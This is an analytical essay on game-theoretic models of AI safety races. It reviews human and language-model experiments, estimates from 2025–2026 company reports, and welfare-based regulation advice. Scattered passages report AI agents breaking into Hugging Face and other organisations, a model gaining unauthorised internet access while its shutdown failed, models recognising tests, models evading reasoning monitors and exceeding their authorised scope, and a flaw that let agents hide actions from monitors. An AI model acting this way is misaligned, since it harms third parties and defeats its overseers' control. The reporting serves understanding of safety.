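Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Based on the published statistics, the true difference is probably within about 6 percentage points of zero, or about 8 if the two members of each pair behaved so similarly that they count as one observation. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of a few points, but large enough to detect anything close to a switch from mostly unsafe to mostly safe play between these two treatments, which lie on opposite sides of the selection threshold.

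The other registered hypotheses were about attitudes to risk. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. That choice didn't predict how often the person acted unsafely in the race, and it mattered no more at 90% than at 60%.

The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results, because a revised model predicted clearer differences at low risk. Unsafe play was more common in this treatment than in the others, but the evidence is fragile. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from each of the other treatments only just reaches significance (p = 0.049). The test also treats paired players as independent, although they reacted to each other throughout the race. The differences between treatments are no longer significant in regressions that account for pairing, age, sex, nationality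 and attitude to risk. Nationality is a concern because the researchers ran the treatments at different times and drew on different groups of people. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed participants at 10%, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%.

In the caption to their main results figure, Fernández Domingos and Han write that unsafe play was significantly higher at 60% and 90% than at 10%. This is almost certainly an error, because their summary statistics and the signs of the test results in the caption itself both show the reverse.

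Players chose unsafe 56% of the time at a disaster risk of 90%. At that risk, two players who were always safe would have earned an average of £1.18 each, and two who were always unsafe would have earned 14p. But against a rival who is sometimes unsafe, a player can earn more by being unsafe just often enough to stay ahead. Suppose a race lasts exactly nine rounds and the rival is unsafe at random 56% of the time. At a risk of 90%, a player who is never unsafe earns about 7 points on average, one who is always unsafe earns about 12, and one who is unsafe in six rounds earns about 37. The best number of unsafe rounds is seven at a risk of 60% and nine at a risk of 10%.

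Frequent unsafe play was therefore a reasonable response to the other participants, even in the compliance zone. The best response also changes gradually as the risk rises, rather than jumping as it does when AS and AU are the only choices.

### Rivals, race position and first moves

The data did not support the registered hypotheses, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. These exploratory findings are weaker evidence than a successful registered test would have been, because the researchers chose what to examine after seeing the results.

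The clearest pattern is that players tended to copy their rivals' last move. In a regression that includes both players' last moves and the distance between them, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one. For example, a player who chose the unsafe move half the time after a rival's safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after a rival's unsafe move.

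People who began with an unsafe move were also more likely to make unsafe moves later. Their odds of doing so were about a third higher in the simplest regression and about a quarter higher in the fullest one, where the difference was no longer significant at the 5% level.

The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, puts the emphasis on race position, but the evidence for that effect is mixed. In the fullest regression, the effect of being ahead depends on what happened in the previous round. Adding up the published coefficients gives the following changes for each step of a player's lead:

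| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| Both players safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −7% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both players unsafe | +23% |

Being behind is significantly associated with more unsafe play only when both players have just been safe. That result is borderline (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the regression estimates that being behind is associated with less unsafe play.

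One possible explanation is that unsafe moves put players ahead, so people who tend to play unsafely are often in the lead. Being ahead can then correlate with unsafe play even if a lead makes any given person more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their regressions don't isolate causes, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

Experiments on patent races, in which players pay for research to reach a prize first, do not show the same pattern. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that tied players invested the most and followers the least. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were not far behind. A follower in these games has to spend money to catch up, whereas the faster option in the AI race also pays more in every round, so a follower there has less reason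 to give up.

The regressions also give different results for the player's own last move. In the main analysis it has no significant effect. In the supplement's registered analysis it is the strongest predictor, and the odds of an unsafe choice fall by almost half after an unsafe move. The effect of the rival's last move is smaller in that analysis and just misses significance. Fernández Domingos and Han nevertheless say the two analyses agree that a player's own last move is important.

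The two regressions probably disagree because the supplementary one gives each pair its own baseline. Some pairs were unsafe much more often than others. The baselines account for that difference, whereas the main regression can attribute part of it to the rival's last move. Since the computer matched players at random, similar behaviour within a pair still suggests that the players influenced each other, but it doesn't show that they did so by copying the last move.

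Pham and colleagues later refitted the main regression on the public data and got almost the same coefficients. This confirms the calculation, although two researchers worked on both papers. Pham's team also trained a statistical model to predict participants' choices from the state of the race, but it did little better than chance (54% balanced accuracy, against 50% for guessing), leaving most of the variation from round to round unexplained.

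### A model with a fourth strategy

To interpret these results, Fernández Domingos and Han extended the evolutionary model to four strategies. They kept AS, AU and conditionally safe (CS) and added the opportunist described earlier, which they call Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS). It starts unsafe and then copies its rival.

CAS again needs only one unsafe move to win against AS. Even at a disaster risk of 90%, it faces only about a 12% chance of disaster on average and earns about 97 points, compared with 59 for two AS players. AS is therefore not an equilibrium of this game in any of the three treatments.

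Against CS, which retaliates, CAS wins only if the race ends after an odd number of rounds. Otherwise they tie. Calculated from the published rules, CAS's payoff against CS is about 62 points when the risk is 60%, slightly more than the 59 that a CS player earns against another CS player. When the risk is 90%, CAS earns only about 47. A population of CS players can therefore resist invasion by CAS at a risk of 90% but not at 60%.

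When imitation closely follows payoffs, AU is the most common strategy in the model at low risk, CAS from a risk of about 20%, and CS from about 60%. The 60% treatment lies just below the switch to CS. Two CAS players are unsafe in every round, so behaviour hardly changes when CAS replaces AU, but it changes completely when CS replaces CAS. In a reconstruction of the model with strong selection, Pham and colleagues found an unsafe share of 99% at a disaster risk of 10%, 98% at 60%, and 2% at 90%.

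Participants' choices are very different from this, and Fernández Domingos and Han had to add a lot of noise to fit them. They set the mutation rate at 0.05, so that players try a random strategy in one update out of 20. The best fit then has an intensity of selection β of 0.01, rather than their reference value of 2. At β = 2, a player will almost certainly copy someone who earned 50 points more. At β = 0.01, the probability is 62%, compared with 50% if players ignored payoffs.

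With this much noise, the boundaries between zones blur. The long-run calculations in earlier sections assume that one strategy takes over before anyone tries another. At a mutation rate of 0.05, several strategies are always present, so a small change in risk near a threshold shifts the mixture slightly instead of switching the whole population from one strategy to another. If developers behaved like these participants, a regulator could not expect safe behaviour just because the disaster risk was slightly above the selection threshold.

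The fit is weak support for the model. The researchers compared its output with only three numbers, the median unsafe shares in the three treatments, and chose the two noise settings to fit the data. Each participant also played only one race and never saw how other pairs did, so nobody could copy a more successful strategy. β therefore describes how varied the choices were, not how strongly people imitate success.

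For the same reason, the experiment can't refute the zones. They describe where a population ends up after many rounds of imitation, and these participants were playing for the first time. A fairer test would let people play many races against new partners and show them, between races, what other players did and earned. The share of unsafe choices might then move in opposite directions in the 60% and 90% treatments.

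### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues tested seven language models with the same payoffs, prize, stopping rule and risk levels. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each risk level.

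A language model can return a valid move without keeping track of the game. To check for this, the researchers put questions about the race to another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and scored 685 answers:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
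| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

Giving Qwen the result of the relevant calculation raised its overall accuracy from 52% to 76%. When the prompt included the immediate consequences of each move, its share of unsafe moves rose from 52% to 61%. The rules already implied these consequences, so a player who understood the rules should not have needed to be told.

The wording of the game also affected play. The researchers put the race into eight stories and replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Play differed from an abstract version of the game in six of the stories when P meant safe, but in none when Q meant safe. Qwen failed the comprehension test for this version, so its moves there are not evidence of a strategy.

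None of the seven models in the main comparison went through this audit, so we don't know whether any of them tracked the race correctly. Qwen's errors don't show that the seven would make the same ones. Claude Opus 5, for example, is newer and much larger than Qwen.

For the five OpenAI and Google models, Pham and colleagues report unsafe shares by risk level. The table adds the human results and the four-strategy model with strong selection:

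| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-strategy model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, and the OpenAI models showed no steady response. None of the five models switched from unsafe to safe play between 60% and 90% risk, where the evolutionary model changes greatly.

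Claude Opus 5 did switch, but at a different point. It was unsafe in nearly every decision at 10% risk and in almost none at 90%. Across all three risk levels, it averaged 33% unsafe decisions over the first five rounds, so it was presumably safe at 60% as well. That would mean it switched at the collective threshold of 0.13, not the selection threshold of 0.66. Opus 5 would then be choosing whatever paid best when both players did the same, which makes sense against a copy of itself. It could also have been following a simpler rule, such as avoiding any risk above a few tens of percent. There is some doubt about these results because the paper puts all of Opus 5's races in groups that began with two safe moves, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 33%.

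Similar averages can also hide large differences in play. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe in 54% of the first five rounds and people did in 56%, but the rival's last move was the best predictor of people's choices and one of the worst predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's. The researchers sorted the opening sequences into 11 common patterns. People used all 11, while three patterns accounted for 95% of GPT-5-nano's races. A group of copies of one model is therefore a poor substitute for a population of different developers, because it contains few different strategies to imitate.

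Instructions about personality had a much larger effect than the rules of the game. Pham and colleagues told some models how cautious or fond of risk the executive running their company was, on a six-level scale. In these models, moving from the most to the least cautious description raised the unsafe share by 51 to 98 percentage points. People's attitudes to risk, as measured by a gamble, had almost no relation to their play. These are different kinds of variable, since the prompt instructs the model how to behave, while the gamble measures a preference the person already has.

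### Races with three to five players

The larger races that Pham and colleagues ran used only the two OpenAI models. The unsafe shares, averaged over the three risk levels, were:

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

The risk dominance test for AS and AU puts the selection threshold in these games at about 0.83 with three players, 0.92 with four and 0.98 with five. At a disaster risk of 90%, a three-player race is therefore in the compliance zone, while races with four or five players are in the dilemma zone. At 60%, all of them are in the dilemma zone. In theory, adding a fourth player should therefore make unsafe behaviour more common at 90% and have little effect at 60%.

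For GPT-5-nano, the unsafe share at 90% rose from 13% with three players to 29% with four. It also rose at 60%, from 18% to 30%, so the increase at 90% doesn't support the prediction. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe more than 80% of the time in every condition.

Each combination of model, risk and group size covers only ten races. The number of players also changes the income from each round and the length of the prompt. In an all-safe group of five, each player loses 0.2 points per round. Even a clear trend could therefore have come from lower income instead of stronger competition.

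The effect of race position was also inconsistent. With no personality instruction, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 20% of decisions when leading and 33% when last. With instructions that favoured risk, it was unsafe more often when leading. The researchers suspect that these results have the same problem as the human data, because a player that is often unsafe tends to move into the lead.

Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they used, mainly because Qwen tracked the race poorly and was sensitive to wording, and because they ran few larger races. Those problems also limit what can be concluded from the results about the zones, because a model that loses track of its position may be responding to something other than the payoffs.

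### The untested effect of race length

Both experiments use one average race length and one prize, so they cover only one moderately short race. No experiment appears to have varied the time to the prize in a race where players choose between safe and unsafe development. The predicted contrast between short and long races therefore remains untested on real players.

The closest experiments concern investment in research. In Kassab and Xie's patent races, the same people put in more effort when they started near the target than when they started far from it. But they earned nothing until the end, so the game had no market income to compare with the prize. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, paid players in every round. The game had an 80% chance of ending after each round in some sessions and a 10% chance in others. Stronger competition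 had a greater discouraging effect on players who were behind when the game was likely to end soon. But that game had no final prize, and neither experiment let players gain speed by taking a risk.

The researchers could test a long race in the laboratory without running hundreds of rounds. Since the ratio of the prize to market income is what matters, they could keep nine rounds and cut the prize from 100 points to 3.6, a tenth of the 36 points that the market pays out. They could also raise the cash value of each point so that players still had a reason to care.

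A smaller prize alone would hardly change the prediction for AS and AU, because the selection threshold would move only from 0.66 to 0.64. But if customers caught unsafe work half the time, the threshold would be about 0.57 with the large prize and 0.09 with the small one. At a disaster risk of 40%, imitation would then favour unsafe development in the short race and safe development in the long one. In both races, the players would earn more if everyone were safe.

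The volunteer experiment is part of a project that could include such a test. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours* describes plans to study how participants respond to penalties for unsafe work, rewards for safe work and safety agreements, none of which are in the published game.

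## What is observed of present AI development

Nobody has measured most of the race model's quantities in real companies. The best public evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from forecasts, company accounts and incident reports. Much of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026.

### When the race might end

Some of the shortest detailed timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August he gave even odds that a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", would be reached before 2029. A company would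 then rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

By November the group had changed its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's expected wait had fallen in three months from about 28 months to less than 14. FutureSearch found that he and Eli Lifland had moved their dates later during 2025, before bringing them forward early in 2026.

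The slow forecasts come from a survey of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it arrives before 2100. Both groups give an 80% chance that it will. The survey counts a system as AGI if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

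Different definitions of the milestone explain less of this gap than one might expect, because the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve as well. Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder to achieve than the survey's AGI, and they still give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They also had different evidence, because the nonprofit evaluator METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic in November, after the survey. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lifland and colleagues call this investigation the biggest reason for their new dates.

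That relies heavily on one company's data, and Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

W counts rounds, so these dates must be converted into rounds to give values for W. If a round is the time between major releases, OpenAI's recent record suggests that it lasts about two months. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* notes that Astra appeared a little under two months after the company's previous model family. A finish at the end of 2027 would then be about seven rounds away, and a finish in 2050 about 145. Determining the type of race also requires an estimate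 of the prize.

The forecasts for 2027 also assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. W is therefore partly a result of what the developers choose.

Developers may act on their own predicted dates in any case. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is unlikely to come true. If Anthropic believes its prediction, it may behave like the optimist in the earlier example.

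### Market income and the value of the prize

Market income is the best documented of these quantities. The table combines figures from Anthropic's share filings, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating loss ($ billion) |
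|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| 2024 | 0.39 | 2.98 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 8.06 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.29 | 0.69 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 0.57 |

The third quarter's revenue is equivalent to about $68 billion a year. The evidence for OpenAI's revenue is much weaker. A newsletter, The Signal, put it at an annual rate of roughly $40 billion in August.

It is unclear which figure in a company's accounts corresponds to b. The model subtracts only the cost of precautions from market income and leaves out the cost of the computing power that a company buys to serve its customers. If b is revenue, Anthropic has a lot of income to protect. If b is operating profit, it is close to zero or negative, and almost any prize makes the race short. The right figure is probably between the two, because the spending includes both the cost of serving current customers and the cost of developing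 the next model.

Anthropic's future spending is no easier to interpret. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic might make such commitments because it expects to win an enormous prize, or because it expects many more paying customers.

A company's market value can't be used to estimate the prize in the race without specifying how much time is left. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar claims. This is about 22 times its annual revenue, and in the standard short race the prize per round is 25 times the market income. The similarity is a coincidence, since dividing by quarterly revenue instead gives 88.

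Valuation also combines the prize with market income. If investors want a return of 10% a year, they would pay $1.5 trillion for a company certain to earn $150 billion a year in profit, even with no final prize. They might pay the same for a company with no market income and a one-in-ten chance of winning a prize worth $15 trillion. So the same valuation is compatible with a B of zero and a B of $15 trillion.

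Valuations can also change while the prize stays the same. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. On the first day of trading, its shares opened at a valuation of about $2 trillion and fell 11% within hours, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

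### The time and money that precautions take

In August 2026, OpenAI gave a rare account of how precautions had affected its research, after agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. The company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. A second pause in September lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

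These pauses give a rough estimate of s. If all development stopped for those 25 days and precautions took up none of OpenAI's other time in half a year, it did 158 days' work in 183 days, which makes s about 1.16. In a short race, the collective threshold is the share of time that precautions take, here about 14%. The selection threshold would be 0.71, compared with 0.78 at the usual s = 1.5.

Both assumptions are wrong, though in opposite directions. Some work continued during the pauses, which makes 1.16 too high, but routine testing takes time even when nothing has gone wrong, which makes it too low. More fundamentally, both pauses followed security failures. If better precautions would have prevented those failures, then unsafe work caused some of the 25 lost days, and its true speed advantage is smaller.

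Other delays are harder to use as evidence. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reported that OpenAI postponed the release of an openly downloadable model in July 2025 to run more safety checks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, explained that the company couldn't take such a model back once it was out. He set no new date, and the delay doesn't show how much longer the checks took than the company's usual testing.

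A company's overall pace is weak evidence about s. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to its use of AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Faster research could still raise s indirectly. Suppose a new model takes ten months of development and two of safety work. Skipping the safety work makes a company 1.2 times as fast. If AI halves the development time but the safety work still takes two months, skipping it makes the company 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic describes a similar problem in its filing, warning that its models may improve faster than its ability to make them safe. If AI speeds up safety work just as much as development, s does not change.

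There is also some evidence on the cost of precautions, c. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If monitoring added 20% to all of that spending, it would cost about 11% of the company's revenue. At that share, the collective threshold in a long race without detection would be 0.11 instead of the usual 0.50. But monitoring is only one precaution, and the calculation applies OpenAI's percentage to Anthropic's spending.

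### Incidents, disaster risk and detection

Incidents became easier to count in 2026. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This number is not an estimate of $p_r$, because OpenAI did not lose everything it had gained. It went on to release new models, and much of the harm from such incidents falls on other organisations.

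The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. OpenAI found these during a broad review begun after the Hugging Face attack, so a company without such a review might report fewer incidents and be more dangerous. To estimate risk from a count, a researcher would also need to know how much unsafe work had taken place.

The absence of any ruined developer is also only weak evidence that the technology is fairly safe rather than very dangerous. Suppose five developers are always unsafe and have completed a tenth of the race, with the risk spread evenly over time. The chance that none of them has had a disaster yet is 63% if $p_r$ is 0.6 and 95% if it is 0.1.

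METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey on the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its size and the way it framed its questions.

Tests of AI models may be becoming less informative. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that its November model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

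Careful testing can miss flaws too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a US government team found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could operate a computer for its user. The team combined them with another kind of attack that worked about half the time. A flaw like this doesn't show that a company skipped its precautions, so even a complete list of flaws would not separate safe developers from unsafe ones.

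Detection is just as hard to estimate. On 20 September, an internal OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet without permission. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. These times measure how well OpenAI monitors its own models, but $p_{fo}$ depends on what customers find out.

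Outside reviewers can learn more than customers. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a weakness that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the problems that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes.

Even if such findings reach the public, customers still have to act on them. Some of Anthropic's customers could act quickly. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue and that many large clients had no long-term contract. A study of detection would need to compare sales before and after the public learned about skipped precautions, and account for the growth of the whole market.

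### Do developers behave like the model's strategies?

Some changes in company policy resemble conditional safety (CS). In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

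But this condition concerns position in the race, whereas a CS developer responds to its rival's conduct. Under Anthropic's new policy, a close race could rule out a pause even if the rival had taken every precaution.

OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 is closer to CS. According to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, which cites Fortune, OpenAI did not rule out releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. But writing an exception into a policy is different from using it, and either company may have changed its policy because it came to think the old rule was impractical.

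OpenAI's pauses don't fit any of the three strategies well. The company paused after its own failures, and in August also because its unreleased Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. It behaved like a developer that learns from its accidents, which the baseline model doesn't include as a strategy.

OpenAI had reasons to stop that were unrelated to its rivals. An agent that escapes its test environment can damage the company's systems and expose it to legal claims. A pause may also reassure customers and governments. It need not cause a long delay, since Astra still appeared less than two months after the previous model family.

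The September pause nevertheless fits poorly with a literal reading of the short race. A company that expected to lose the whole prize by playing one safe round would probably not stop for 11 days unless it had a comfortable lead or feared a disaster more than losing. OpenAI may have thought that the finish was further away, or that a few days would not decide the winner.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A safe developer would do this, but it is also ordinary quality control, since customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI still stayed in the race. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented a successor that beat GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

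Anthropic's conduct in September also has more than one explanation. In an essay on 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the company launched Claude Opus 5.5 within two weeks. The Korea Times links the launch to competition from Astra and the coming share sale. A company in the dilemma zone could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. But a quick launch is not necessarily unsafe, and Anthropic may have finished its tests before Amodei published the essay.

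Anthropic's response to the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy may be a better test of its behaviour than Amodei's promise to take "as long as is necessary", which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported on the day the company's shares began trading. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who promised a report on where the company stood against the policy.

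To show that developers follow CS, researchers would need a dated record of precautions at several companies. It should show one company's precautions weakening after a rival cuts its own, and recovering after the rival restores them. Companies have reasons to keep such details private. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the missing passages were commercially sensitive and partly because they could help others go faster.

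### Which regime the evidence favours

Whether present AI development is a short or a long race depends on what counts as the prize. If the prize is having the best model on the market, each race lasts only a few months. Anthropic responded to Astra within weeks, and OpenAI had released another model by November. If a lead takes two months to win and lasts two months, even a leader that took every customer would earn only about as much as the whole market earned during the race. That puts these races either between the short and long regimes or in the long one.

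If the prize is lasting dominance through AI that can do its own research, the finish date matters much more. The table adds up market income from October 2026 to the finish, starting from the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, about $108 billion a year. The race is clearly short if the prize is at least ten times that total, and market income dominates if the prize is at most a quarter of it. The table shows both thresholds, with all amounts in trillions of dollars.

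| Finish and sales | Income before the finish | Clearly short if the prize exceeds | Market income dominates if the prize is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027, constant sales | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| End of 2027, sales up 47% each quarter | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.12 |
| End of 2050, constant sales | 2.6 | 26 | 0.7 |
| End of 2050, sales averaging $1 trillion a year | 24 | 240 | 6 |

The second row uses Anthropic's growth rate between the second and third quarters of 2026. The calculation uses revenue for b, which makes the races look longer than if b were profit. Leaving out other developers makes them look shorter.

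A prize of more than $5 trillion is about three times Anthropic's value at the offer price. Lasting control of systems that could do all white-collar work might well be worth that much. The evidence therefore favours a short race if the forecasts for 2027 are roughly right and the winner can keep the prize. If the race instead finished in 2050 and sales averaged $1 trillion a year, the same $5 trillion would be only a fifth of total market income, and the race would be long.

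Whether the winner would keep the prize is at least as uncertain as the date. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Rivals might also reach the same point a few months later. In either case, the runner-up would receive something, which would make unsafe development easier to displace.

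## When the model supports regulation

*To Regulate or Not* recommends that regulators step in only where imitation leads developers away from the behaviour that would earn them the most. In a short race, that means enforcing safety in the dilemma zone. In a long race, it means encouraging risk-taking in the reversed dilemma, where imitation favours safe developers although all of them would earn more by being unsafe.

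The advice for long races is less well supported, because much of the reversed dilemma disappears once conditionally safe (CS) developers bear their own disaster risk.

In a 2021 article for The Conversation, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts gave general readers the simpler advice to prioritize the races due to end soonest. They wrote that developers who ignored safety always won the quick races, which leaves out the compliance zone. Someone who read only the article might conclude that every short race needs regulation, including those where it is unnecessary according to the paper.

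*A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, a short 2021 summary by Han, Santos and colleagues, does include the condition that individual and social interests must conflict. Its sentence on long races is confusing, though, because saying that low-risk unsafe development "should be regulated for society's benefit" sounds like a call for restraint, whereas the full paper argues that regulators should encourage it.

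### Whose welfare counts

In all this advice, welfare means the developers' average payoff. It excludes the patients whose scans the software reads, the hospitals, and anyone else a disaster might hurt.

Economists who model AI races also often use the developers' joint payoff as their benchmark. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing labs with a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. He notes that this differs from a social optimum because it omits consumers' gains and any losses outside the labs. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, use the firms' joint profit. This kind of benchmark can show when firms would want a rule for themselves, but it may miss cases where the public needs a rule that the firms don't want.

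The following calculation adds outside harm to the short race. Suppose that a disaster costs outsiders h times a safe developer's share of the prize per round. Counting that share as 1, all-safe development is worth 1 per developer. All-unsafe development is worth s(1 − $p_r$) to the developer and costs outsiders $p_r h$ on average. Safety is better for everyone taken together when 1 > s(1 − $p_r$) − $p_r h$, or

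$$p_r > \frac{s-1}{s+h}.$$

With h = 0 this is the old collective threshold, 1 − 1/s. The selection threshold doesn't change, because developers copy whoever earns more and the harm to outsiders doesn't reduce anyone's earnings. At s = 1.5 the results are:

| Outside harm (h) | Collective threshold | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.78 |
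| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 to 0.78 |

If the prize for the best scan reader is worth 8 billion, each safe firm's share is 4 billion. The total harm at h = 10 is then about 27 billion rather than 40 billion, because an unsafe race lasts only two-thirds as many rounds as a safe one. At a disaster risk of 0.2, the firms are in the innovation zone, where the published advice is to leave them alone. Each firm earns 1.2 by being unsafe, but outsiders lose an average of 2 per firm.

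Outsiders can also gain from speed. Patients, for example, benefit if a good scan reader arrives sooner. Suppose a working product is worth g times as much to outsiders as to its developer, they gain from early arrival in the same proportion, and a disaster destroys those gains too. The threshold is then (s − 1)/(s + h/(1 + g)). With h = 10 and g = 4, it is 0.14. If patients instead keep the benefits after a disaster, it is 0.22. Large benefits to users are therefore a reason to tolerate some risk, but in both cases the innovation zone is still smaller than the model implies.

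The same objection applies to the advice to monitor less in long races. In the earlier example with a disaster risk of 0.25, customers catch unsafe work half the time. Imitation leads both firms to act safely, and each earns 1 per round. If the regulator stops all monitoring and detection falls to zero, imitation leads both firms to act unsafely, and each earns 1.5. Each firm gains 0.5 but has a one-in-four chance of a disaster. The change is a net loss if outsiders lose more from a disaster than the ruined firm itself, which loses 2 per round.

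So in this example, less monitoring helps only if outsiders lose less than the firm that caused the disaster. The same amount of harm, 2 per round, also removes the reversed dilemma that the published payoffs produce without detection. Neither calculation includes the value of monitoring to customers.

### When a disaster reaches everyone

In the baseline model, a developer can protect itself from disaster by developing AI safely. But an existential catastrophe would also ruin firms that took every precaution and firms that never joined the race.

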